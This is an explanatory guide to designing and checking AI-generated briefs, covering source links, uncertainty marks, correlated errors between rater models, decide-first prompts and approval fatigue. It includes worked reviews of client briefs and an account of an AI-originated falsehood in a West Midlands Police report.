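A brief that arrives ten minutes before a call leaves the adviser time to look up about three claims, at three minutes each. If it arrives the evening before, she can check more claims and ask a colleague about any that look odd, but balances may change overnight. A product can deal with both problems by sending the brief a day ahead, refreshing the figures an hour before the call and listing what changed. Without that list, she would have to reread everything or trust a balance she checked yesterday.

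There is little direct evidence on timing. Neither the hospital trial by Tao and colleagues nor Shaw and Nave's study with timed puzzles compared early advice with late advice. Early delivery also doesn't help if the adviser still opens the brief at 9:50. The product could reserve ten minutes for review in her calendar, but that would use up some of the time the brief was supposed to save.

### Length and polish

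A shorter brief contains fewer errors. Polish also matters, because people check fewer facts when Claude has made them a finished document. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that users mistake a polished style for reliability and read any plain statement as a confident one.

Making the material look rougher might make readers more careful, but it would also slow them down, and there is little evidence that it works. There is slightly better evidence for splitting the text into separate statements. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which people found a data analysis easier to verify when the software divided it into editable steps and assumptions.

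Suppose the couple's brief contains the sentence "He is uneasy about shares, so with university fees due from 2028, a move into bonds would suit them." The product could print this as three lines: the information from the note, the date the fees start and the model's suggestion. The adviser can then strike out one line without losing the others. The brief reads less smoothly, and she has to connect the facts herself.

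### Links to the exact passage

Source links have some of the most encouraging evidence of any design choice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which clickable sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on correct ones. The increased reliance on correct answers matters too, because people would lose the benefit of good answers if a design only made them suspicious.

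To provide such links, the product has to record the source of each claim as the model writes it. The record must include the document, its version and the location of the passage. For a calculated figure, it must include the inputs and the formula. The link should open the right page with the balance highlighted so the adviser doesn't have to search for it.

Since people rarely click through to sources, the product should print short passages beside the claims they support. Suppose a brief for a married couple, Jack and Joan, says that Jack is uneasy about equities, and the source is a note from last year that reads "J. uneasy about equities." An adviser who sees the note beside the claim will notice the ambiguity without opening anything. Printing every passage would double the length of the brief, so the builder has to choose which claims get one.

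Links to source passages fail in several ways. The passage may be about something else, which a reader will discover only by opening it. Software can catch some of these cases by checking whether the figure in the claim also appears in the passage. The source may also be out of date or wrong, and information the model left out has no link to check. The suggested move into bonds has no source passage because the model came up with it. The product should label it as a suggestion and link it to the claims it depends on, so that the adviser knows to reconsider it if one of them turns out to be wrong.

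### Marks on uncertain claims

A product can also mark the claims most likely to be wrong, for example with an amber dot. Suppose a 40-claim brief contains two errors, and the product marks six claims that include, on average, one of the errors. If the adviser checks those six and recognises 80 percent of the errors she checks, she catches 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent of the errors on average, twice the 20 percent she would catch by checking ten claims at random.

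The benefit depends on how well the product can identify doubtful claims. The obvious method is to ask the model how confident it is, but Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable uncertainty estimates are still hard to compute for language models. Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and treat agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. Ding (2026) tested this in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which are now old. On graduate-level science questions where at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time.

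Most claims in a brief are much easier than those questions, and newer models make fewer mistakes. But a model given the wrong client's file will give the same wrong balance 50 times in a row.

Facts about the records are a sounder basis for marks than the model's assessment of itself. Software can detect that two systems give different balances, that a note is three years old, that two entries share an account number or that a claim has no source. The adviser also learns what to look for, which she can't learn from a figure such as "72 percent confident".

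Marking some claims can make the rest of the brief look safe. In the example, the 34 unmarked claims still contain one error on average, and an adviser who used to spot-check them may stop. The product can counter this by prompting her to check one randomly chosen unmarked claim in each brief. The firm could also use those checks to estimate how often unmarked claims are wrong.

### A second model's rating

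Other AI models can rate a claim instead. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that a model's ratings of answers to surgical patients' questions were close to physicians' ratings in one evaluation. A rating like this would be cheap enough to run on every brief.

The team in Pakistan that found AI-trained physicians following flawed advice has since tested whether ratings help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to two groups. Both groups worked through six written cases and could consult or ignore a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

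The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light. Reviewers scored each physician's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians who saw the accuracy cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

Lahore University of Management Sciences set out the rules for the light in its registered plan for the trial. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determines the colour. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if it is above that level but below 100 percent, and green if all three models are 100 percent confident. One of the three raters is also the model that gave the advice.

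The result is promising but imprecise. In the team's first trial, flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points, so the cues may have recovered about half of that loss, though the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT. The interval runs from almost no benefit to nearly 14 points. The 7.6-point gain is an average over all six cases, so if it came entirely from the three with planted errors, the average gain in those cases was about 15 points. The physicians saw the benchmark figure and the light together, so the effect of each is unknown.

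A more serious concern is that the researchers wrote the errors into the recommendations, so GPT-5.1 had no particular tendency to rate them as correct. In ordinary use, the first model makes the errors itself, and the raters may make the same ones. A light based on their ratings would then be green or orange beside a wrong claim, which could be worse than no light.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, provide a formula for how often this happens. If two models accept false claims at rates *p₁* and *p₂*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

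*share of false claims both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))*

Suppose each model accepts 10 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept only 1 percent, and the second model would miss 10 percent of the first one's errors. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept about 4.2 percent, so the second model misses 42 percent of the first one's errors. In a brief with two such errors, it would let through about 0.85 on average instead of 0.2.

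Gorbett and colleagues found the 0.36 average for pairs of models from the same family, using one method of reading the models' verdicts from their internal activity. For models from different families, the average was 0.26, which in this example would still leave a third of the errors unflagged. Measured directly, the benefit of mixing families was tiny. Both models accepted 9.8 percent of the false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9 percent in mixed pairs. With another method of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse. A builder should therefore choose the most accurate checker available before considering who made it.

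Other studies also find that models tend to make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The raters for the traffic light came from the same three model families.

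Adding more raters doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model got 90.5 percent right. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote. The paper concludes that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources.

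For a brief, grounding means giving the second model the custodian's statement and asking whether the statement supports the brief's claim, instead of asking whether the claim sounds right. This should catch a balance that the first model copied wrongly, but it won't catch a mistake in the statement or an ambiguous note that both models read the same way.

The Lahore colour scheme would also need changing. Green requires complete confidence from all three raters, so in a brief with 40 claims nearly every line might turn orange, and the adviser would soon ignore the colour.

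### Explanations that make checking easier

In experiments, readers have often failed to notice when an AI's reasons are bad, although many products explain their suggestions on the assumption that readers will notice. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, including the wrong ones, though noticing an inconsistency in an explanation made them more careful. One interpretation is that people treat the mere presence of reasons as a sign of competence.

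*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that earlier experiments mostly used explanations that took as much effort to check as the task itself. One experiment asked people to guess the calories in a meal and gave the AI's estimate for each ingredient as the explanation. Checking those estimates is about as hard as guessing the total, so people might as well accept the AI's answer.

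The team tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, explanations didn't change how often people followed wrong advice. In harder mazes, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze alone, explanations reduced how often they did. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance more.

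The two sets of findings are compatible, because an explanation helps when it makes checking easier than doing the task, and otherwise it may just be persuasive. Suppose the AI counts an account twice and so reports that the couple holds 70 percent of their savings in shares. A list of the accounts in the total, with their account numbers, lets the adviser spot the duplicate in seconds. A paragraph on why retired people should hold fewer shares gives her nothing to check and makes the wrong figure look more important.

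*How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (Behavioural Insights Team, 2025) describes an online experiment with 3,793 British and American adults. The team offered people magazine subscriptions. The choices sometimes included a pointless "decoy" option, meant to make the most expensive subscription look like a bargain. In the team's own trials, the chatbot could identify the decoy as a trick and then call the expensive subscription the most logical choice. The decoy influenced people more when they had the chatbot's advice than when they had none.

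An explanation's effect may also depend on the reader. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* refers to an August 2026 study of AI skin diagnosis whose title reports "divergent impacts" on clinicians and lay people. A builder who tests explanations on advisers shouldn't assume the same explanations will work for clients.

### Asking for the user's view first

In a decide-first step, users give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported the original experiments on this step in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), before chatbots were in wide use. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 percent of the time.

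Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others faced one of three obstacles, which the researchers called cognitive forcing functions. They had to answer first and could then revise, or wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click to request it. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient when the AI was wrong.

| | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong suggestion |
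|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| With a forcing function | 27% | 48% |

The forcing functions thus recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Over all the meals, including those where the AI was right, people did about equally well with and without the forcing functions. The three versions didn't differ significantly, so a 30-second wait may work about as well as making people answer. Participants found these designs more complex. When the AI was uncertain, telling people how confident it was did no better than an explanation alone.

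Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence with AI recommendations. Three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias the recommendations caused, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that in Buçinca's work, too, the people who benefited most were already inclined to reason carefully, so the step may be least useful for the readers a manager is most worried about.

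Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied a task closer to reviewing a brief. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as improving the minutes of a council meeting, each with an AI-written plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. After a first look, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed. A third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

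People who looked for assumptions overlooked the errors least often, and people who considered failures did so most often. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. This comparison therefore doesn't fully support the abstract's statement that the assumptions step "most effectively reduced overreliance."

A second analysis in the paper even gives the assumptions group lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group, with an odds ratio of 0.45. But it also shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, while the simple averages show the reverse, so the researchers may have coded the outcome backwards. If they did, the assumptions step led to more accurate feedback than the plain click. Until someone settles this, the experiment is weak support for adding such a step.

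Ghosh and colleagues also watched 12 other people work. While answering the prompts, participants often went back to source material they had skipped. For a brief, this may be the most useful effect a question can have.

When the AI's answer is good, withholding it deprives people of useful help. In one of BIT's scenarios, people had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned of a better room that was free. Without AI, they were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel if they had already paid the full price instead of a small deposit. Advice from a chatbot cut that gap to 16 points, while a chatbot that only encouraged reflection made no significant difference. Of the people who started, 65 percent finished with the reflective chatbot, 70 percent with the one that gave advice and 94 percent with no AI, though waiting for replies caused some of the dropout.

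A decide-first step makes most sense for a few important claims that the adviser could know from memory. If the product asked her about all 40 claims, she would soon type anything to get through. Before showing the line about Jack, it could ask, "Who was uneasy about shares?" If she answers "Joan", either she or the brief is wrong, and she has a reason to read the note. She has no memory of a new client, so the product has to accept "I don't know" and can then add the question to the meeting agenda.

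Trainees may also benefit from explaining their own reasoning before they see the AI's. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a teaching framework in which junior doctors do this, partly to make sure they learn to reason without AI.

### Required approvals and general warnings

Requiring approval works well for actions such as sending an email, but little evidence supports it as a check on accuracy. The closest test is of the "Proceed" button in the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues. They interviewed 12 people who had tried the button and both kinds of question. Seven called the button the least useful, and none thought it supported critical thinking.

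Repetition probably weakens approvals further. Suppose a product asks the adviser to approve ten claims in each brief, and she reads three briefs a day. She gets 150 requests in a five-day week. If 5 percent of the claims are wrong, "yes" is the right answer to about 142 of them, and she learns to click it. This habit is often called approval fatigue. There are no published approval rates for briefs, but the programmers who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code approved it more often over time, perhaps partly because the code improved.

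A firm can limit reflexive approval by asking advisers to approve less often. One approval per brief would mean 15 requests a week. The firm can also replace the yes-or-no button with a question that an adviser can't answer by reflex. For a large withdrawal, the product could leave the account balance blank and have the adviser enter it from the custodian's statement. She then can't copy the figure from the brief, and the software can compare her entry with the AI-generated figure. This takes her a minute or more, so it suits only claims where an error would be expensive.

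Ibrahim and colleagues list disclaimers and opening statements about a model's limits among the possible remedies for overreliance. A general warning, such as "AI can make mistakes", is easy to add, but if it is identical on every brief, it doesn't help the adviser judge the one she is reading, and she will probably stop noticing it within a week. The benchmark figure in the Lahore trial was a more specific warning, though we can't tell from the trial whether it would have worked without the traffic light.

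Benchmark scores can also overstate how well a model performs in practice. Liu and colleagues report that advanced models scored 84 to 93 percent on medical licensing exams but 45 to 69 percent on tasks drawn from practice. A firm that audits its briefs can print a better figure, such as "Last month, 5 percent of the claims in these briefs were wrong, most often totals across several accounts." The adviser then knows where to look for errors. The firm has to keep this figure up to date, since an old error rate may mislead her about a new model.

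### A layout for the client brief

For the retired couple, a builder could combine these measures. The product would send the brief the evening before the call. The top line would give the error rate from the latest audit and list what the model didn't search, such as the office chat system. The product would then handle each claim according to how it is likely to be wrong.

| Claim | What the product does | What the adviser does |
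|---|---|---|
| The joint account holds $412,000 | Prints the custodian's figure, account number and date beside it, with a link | Compares the two figures |
| Shares make up 70% of their savings | Lists the accounts in the total, with an amber mark because two entries share a number | Opens the list and removes the duplicate |
| The household is up 5.1% this year | Links to the calculation, with a mark only if a separate program gets a different result | Nothing, unless there is a mark |
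| University fees start in 2028 | Links to the entry in the planning software | Nothing, unless the product picks this claim for a random check |
| Jack was uneasy about shares | Asks who was uneasy, then shows the claim and the sentence from the note | Chooses Jack, Joan, both or "I don't know" |
| Suggest moving 5% from shares to bonds | Labels it as a suggestion and hides it until she has dealt with the 70% figure and the question about Jack | Decides whether it still makes sense |

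If the couple have five accounts and each balance takes ten seconds to compare, the adviser spends 50 seconds on balances. If she also allows a minute for the amber mark, 20 seconds for the question about Jack and 30 seconds for one random check, the review takes two minutes and 40 seconds, plus the time to read the brief. Once she removes the duplicate account, the product should recalculate the share of savings, the return and the suggestion, and show her which lines changed.

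The product asks for approval only when she saves the brief to the couple's record or sends a proposal to trade. An hour before the call, it refreshes the balances and lists any that have changed. If she answered "I don't know" to the question about Jack, the agenda includes asking both partners how they feel about shares.

The layout combines ideas from separate findings, and they might not work well together. Before adopting it for everyone, the firm could give half its advisers the new version and half the old one, with the same seeded errors in both. It should count the errors each group catches and the minutes each group spends. It should also count how often advisers skip the question about Jack or answer it in under two seconds, and remove the question if most of them do.

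## Reviewing a brief step by step

Even with a well-designed brief, the adviser has to decide which claims to check in the minutes before a call. The choice depends on what kinds of errors briefs contain, because a check that catches one kind can miss another. Most published error counts come from similar texts, such as research reports, meeting notes, patient summaries and AI search answers.

### How errors get into a brief

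A language model writes whatever is likely to come next, so if the files contain nothing about a client's pension, it may make up plausible details. When the model has files to work from, though, it seems to invent facts less often than it miscopies them. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) traced the numbers in papers by AI research agents back to the agents' own files. Of 53 unsupported claims, only six included a number that appeared nowhere in the files.

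The other 47 were wrong details, meaning the number existed but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One agent reported an overhead factor of 1.57, taken from a log entry for a step that lasted 1.57 seconds. In a client brief, last year's return might appear as this year's. If the adviser searched the files for that number, she would find it and might think she had confirmed the claim, so she also needs to read the label beside it.

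Models also invent sources. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), 3 to 13 percent of the web addresses the systems cited were made up. A working link is weak evidence that a citation is real. Of the 100 fabricated citations from a leading AI conference in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), 29 had a real link or identifier that belonged to an unrelated paper.

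The largest count of unsupported claims is in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), which compared 98,020 claims in the overviews with the pages they cited. A cited page contradicted 2.7 percent of the claims, no cited page mentioned another 7.0 percent, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4 percent. The total of 11.0 percent is probably too high, because the researchers' software couldn't read social media or video pages. On the most generous assumption about those pages, the total falls to 5.3 percent. A source's reputation had little to do with how faithfully the overviews reported it, so claims that cite reputable sources still need to be checked.

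Harder material seems to produce more errors. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found that 27 percent of the claims they sampled from AI research reports lacked support, though they deliberately sampled important and risky claims. When several agents share the work, they can also introduce errors as they pass information along. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced 84.7 percent of the errors in one such research system's final reports to the agent that coordinates the others. Most of these were citation mistakes.

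Facts in a brief can be out of date because nobody has updated the file or because the model relied on old training data, which *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists among the causes of false output. A study by the EBU (2025), Europe's association of public broadcasters, found major accuracy problems, such as outdated information, in 20 percent of AI answers to news questions. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* gives examples from the study in which assistants named a former German chancellor and a former head of NATO as the current ones. Newer systems still make these errors. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reported outdated answers about voting and candidates shortly before the American midterms.

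A brief can credit a view to the wrong person when several people spoke or a note uses initials. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learned which questions about a meeting AI assistants tended to answer badly. It found failures in 5.2 percent of answers from the best of three models and 15.3 percent from the weakest. In about one failure in six, the answer named the wrong speaker. Users would normally see lower failure rates, because the system looked for weak spots. In a comparison, it found failures in 7.1 percent of answers, compared with 2.9 percent for random questions.

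Models can also confuse two people or firms with similar names, especially in the parts of a brief that draw on the public web. LLM Listed's *AI assistants confuse one in 20 companies with an entirely different business* (2026) provides an estimate for companies, but LLM Listed published it to launch a service that deals with such problems.

Omissions appear to be common. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected doctors' comments on 147 AI summaries of patients' notes. The doctors reported missing information 46 times and invented or wrong information five times. One summary left out the patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, which was mentioned in a note it drew on. The model was an early GPT-4 that could read only a few notes at once, so newer tools should miss less, but a model that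 can read more notes may still choose the wrong things to include.

Researchers have found similar gaps when comparing AI with people who did their own searches. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), an expert found 194 papers for a literature review, and three older AI tools each found 11 to 18 of them. One of the tools also found 157 relevant papers that the expert had missed. *Comparing Five Generative AI Chatbots’ Answers to LLM-Generated Clinical Questions* (Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues, 2025) found that at least 132 of 225 chatbot answers lacked something in a medical information specialist's summary, but didn't assess whether the missing points mattered.

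A brief can also mislead by its emphasis, even if every sentence is true. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an experiment by Sim, Eiger and Kohno, who had two AI systems summarise short animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian. Of the 20 summaries, 19 didn't mention the collision. A client brief might similarly have a page on returns and one line on a recent bereavement. Few studies count misleading emphasis separately, but 27 percent of the failures that Khairy and colleagues found were overconfident paraphrases, and 13 percent made a decision sound more final than it was.

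People make such mistakes too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians found 11 inaccuracies in AI summaries of simulated patient records and 12 in summaries by other clinicians.

### Which check finds which error

| Error | Reading the brief | Opening the source | A fresh search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Only if it clashes with something the reader knows | Usually, because the source doesn't contain it | Often, though finding nothing isn't proof |
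| Wrong detail | Rarely | Usually, if the reader also checks the label | Sometimes |
| Outdated fact | Only if the reader knows of the change | Shows how old the source is, but not what has changed since | Usually |
| View credited to the wrong person | Only if the reader knows both people | Usually, unless the note is ambiguous | Rarely, so it is better to ask the person |
| Two people or firms confused | Sometimes, if the details don't fit together | Only if the reader checks an address, birth date or account number | Often |
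| Missing item | Only if the reader expected it | Only if the reader looks beyond the linked passage | Often |
| Misleading emphasis | Rarely | Only if the reader looks at the whole document | Sometimes |

### Ten minutes with a brief

Someone with ten minutes can do all three checks. The times below assume an 800-word brief with source links, so each lookup takes about half a minute.

1. Before opening the brief, write down what you already know and what you expect it to cover (1 minute).
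2. Read it and mark the claims you will say aloud or act on (3 minutes).
3. Open the source for each marked claim (3 minutes).
4. Check the dates and identities behind those claims (1 minute).
5. Make one search, in your own words, for what is missing (1½ minutes).
6. Decide whether to use, repair or discard the brief (½ minute).

Without links, three minutes may be enough for only one lookup, which should go to the claim where an error would cost the most.

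Writing things down first helps because a brief can change what people think they remember. In the experiment by Sim, Eiger and Kohno, people who read a summary with a wrong detail tended to misremember the clip they had watched. A list of expected topics also helps the reader notice if one is missing from the brief.

Suppose the adviser is about to meet a new client, Ruth Adler, who owns half of a printing company and is thinking of selling it. The two-page brief makes 40 claims, two of which are wrong. It states that Ruth wants to retire at 60 and that Dalton Foods, a food manufacturer, accounts for 40 percent of the company's sales.

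The adviser has spoken to Ruth once, briefly. She writes down that Ruth is 58, has a business partner and seemed in no hurry to sell. She expects the brief to cover ownership, offers, tax, family, retirement plans and the state of the business.

Then she reads the brief and marks six claims: Ruth's retirement age, her half share, an offer of $2.4 million for the company, a retirement account of $310,000, the sales to Dalton, and a suggestion to put the proceeds into bonds because Ruth will need the money within two years. She leaves out claims she won't use, such as the year the company was founded. The retirement age already looks odd to her, because Ruth didn't seem to be in a hurry.

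The suggestion has no source, so she opens the sources for the other five points. A colleague's note of an earlier call reads, "Partner wants out at 60. RA happy to work to 65." The model attributed the partner's plan to Ruth. This error removes the reason for the bonds, since Ruth may not need the money for seven years. The sources support her half share, the offer and the account balance. The source for Dalton is an email from Ruth's accountant, which gives the same 40 percent figure as the brief.

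Next she checks identities and dates. The account statement has Ruth's full name and date of birth, so it doesn't belong to another R. Adler. The offer is from last month. But the accountant's email is seven months old, and the adviser can't tell from its date whether anything has changed since.

For the fresh search, the adviser types the printing company's name into a search engine and limits the results to the past month. A local newspaper reports that Dalton Foods closed its factory last week and owes money to suppliers including Ruth's company. She could not have learned this from her own files.

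She decides to repair the brief. She corrects the retirement age, deletes the suggestion about bonds and replaces the claim about Dalton with a question for Ruth about whether the offer still stands now that the company has lost its largest customer.

If the brief had described a different Ruth Adler, the adviser should have discarded it and relied on her own notes. She should also discard a brief when several marked claims turn out to be wrong for unrelated reasons, because the unmarked claims are unlikely to be more accurate. Here the two errors have separate causes, but she has corrected them and the other sources supported the brief, so she can reasonably keep it.

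She still hasn't checked the other 34 claims. If one of them comes up in the meeting, she can ask Ruth about it instead of stating it as fact. If one of the errors had been in the company's founding year, she would have missed it, but the mistake would have done little harm.

### Why random spot checks can't clear a brief

The adviser could instead check ten of the 40 claims at random and trust the brief if all ten are right. Assume for now that a check always recognises an error. The first error has a 30 in 40 chance of being among the unchecked claims. If it is, the second has a 29 in 39 chance of being there too:

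*chance of missing both errors = 30/40 × 29/39 = 56%*

So she finds at least one error 44 percent of the time. She finds both only 6 percent of the time (10/40 × 9/39).

| Claims checked at random, out of 40 | Chance of finding at least one of two errors | Chance of finding both |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 1% |
| 10 | 44% | 6% |
| 20 | 76% | 24% |
| 31 | 95% | 60% |
| 39 | 100% | 95% |

To have a 95 percent chance of finding both errors, she would have to check 39 of the 40 claims. Random lookups do even worse in Ruth's brief, because the source for the Dalton claim agrees with it, so opening that source wouldn't reveal the error. Opening ten sources at random would reveal the wrong retirement age 25 percent of the time.

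Finding ten correct claims is weak evidence that the rest are correct. If each claim independently has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, a 40-claim brief has a 13 percent chance of containing no errors. After ten claims have passed a perfect check, that chance rises only to 21 percent. Random checks suit an audit of many briefs, but a person about to rely on one brief should choose which claims to check based on how she will use them.

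### When the AI guides the check

The adviser could save effort by asking the assistant which claims to look into. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested something similar in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first saw a long answer from GPT-4, which was right 75 percent of the time. They knew that the model was usually right, but not always.

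For each question, participants then did about 20 minutes of online research without AI. Half of them had a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, the list included looking up the two words the choice depended on.

People with the list got 73 percent of the questions right, and people without it got 74 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups would have done about as well by copying GPT-4 every time. Another ten people, who did the research without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73 percent. Their scores varied widely, and two of them scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment.

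The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have taken any detail they could confirm as support for the conclusion. Similarly, if the adviser confirms Ruth's age, her share of the company and the offer, she may find the brief's retirement claim more credible, although none of those facts shows when Ruth wants to retire.

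Poor guidance may explain part of the result. Experts judged only about 40 percent of the suggested points likely to help a non-expert, although every list for a wrong answer contained at least one such point. The guided group did slightly worse in the first wave, but not in the second, when the researchers offered a bonus for correct answers and changed the instructions. The model dates from 2023, and a current one would probably suggest better points.

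The study didn't test whether a model can correct its own answer when asked, but it gives little reason to treat the same system's guidance as an independent check. Asking the assistant what might be wrong with a brief takes little effort and may reveal a mistake. But if the assistant finds nothing wrong, the adviser should still open the sources.

The reviewer may get more from asking the model to argue against a claim. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people discussed questions with an older model, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Those who read both arguments did better on questions the model got wrong, though not significantly better overall.

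A separate system that finds its own evidence can help reviewers who know the subject. Huang and colleagues had specialists judge claims in AI research reports on their own fields. The claims included 143 with known answers, 120 of which contained planted errors. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8 percent of these 143 correctly, so they must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 false ones. After they reviewed verdicts and evidence from three checking agents in turn, their accuracy rose to 90.9 percent. When the specialists had been right and the agent was wrong, they usually kept their own answer.

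Some of that gain may have come from seeing the same claims several times. The specialists could also weigh the evidence, which Recchia's participants were poorly equipped to do in unfamiliar fields. An adviser who uses a second system should ask it for the passage that supports or contradicts each claim and read that passage herself.

### Patients, hearings and exams

For a patient summary, the doctor should mark allergies, current drugs and doses, and any diagnosis that would change the treatment. Because summaries often omit things, she should also read the full medication list and latest notes, even where the summary doesn't link to them. She should check reasons as well as facts. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, one AI summary attributed a higher dose of metformin to worsening diabetes, when the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated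 the drug well. Asking the patient what has changed since the last visit can replace the fresh search.

In a pilot study, *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, doctors often reviewed charts faster, without losing accuracy, when they had summaries that linked to the original notes. Patients who prepare their own summaries can compare them with clinic letters and drug labels. They should ask the doctor or pharmacist about anything they can't judge, such as a possible drug interaction.

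In a hearing note, a lawyer should mark the claims about who said what, what the judge decided and when things are due. She should read several lines of the transcript on either side of each marked statement, because the note may have dropped a "probably" or a condition. If the transcript seems to name the wrong speaker, she should listen to the recording. Searching the transcript for each participant's name can reveal an objection the note left out, and the court's record of the case will show whether a deadline has moved. If she attended the hearing, she should write down what she remembers before she reads the note.

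A student who is new to a subject can't tell which claims in a set of revision notes look wrong. She can use the syllabus in place of her own expectations and tick off each topic the notes cover. She should mark the definitions, formulas and worked examples, and check them against the course textbook. She should also solve a few textbook problems using only the notes and compare her answers with the printed ones. If she gets one wrong, she should find out whether the mistake is hers or in the notes. A general web search is a weaker check, since Recchia's participants often reached the wrong answer after 20 minutes of research.

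She can practise spotting errors on a topic she has already mastered. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* includes a 15-minute group exercise in which people have Claude write about something they know well, then look for statements that seem right but may be wrong, omissions and unchecked assumptions. The exercise won't tell her whether her notes on a new topic are right. When those notes disagree with the textbook, she should ask her teacher. If they disagree on several basic points, she should discard the notes and revise from the textbook.

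## Who answers for a brief that nobody checked

When several people handle a brief, each can assume that someone earlier checked it, so even a ten-minute review may never happen. At West Midlands Police in England, a claim about a football match that never took place went from an AI tool to a public safety committee in seven weeks without anyone stopping it. MPs waited another 11 weeks for an accurate account of where it came from.

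### A match that never took place

Aston Villa, a Birmingham football club, were due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. On 5 September, the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. According to a letter to MPs from Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, the manager emailed the answer that day to the "silver commander", who was planning the policing of the match and noted it in his plan. The manager also presented it on 17 September to the "gold" meeting, where senior officers set the strategy. It then went into a report, dated 23 October, for Birmingham City Council's Safety Advisory Group, which advised on whether visiting fans could attend.

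The report stated that Maccabi had played West Ham United in the Europa Conference League on 9 November 2023. West Ham actually played the Greek club Olympiacos that evening, in a different competition.

Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, listed this among eight inaccuracies in the report. Cooke was then chief inspector of constabulary, the official who inspects police forces. Most of the other seven exaggerated the violence of Maccabi fans at a match in Amsterdam in 2024. For example, the report described fans "throwing innocent members of the public into the river". Dutch police told the inspectors that the only person who went into the water was a Maccabi supporter, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group.

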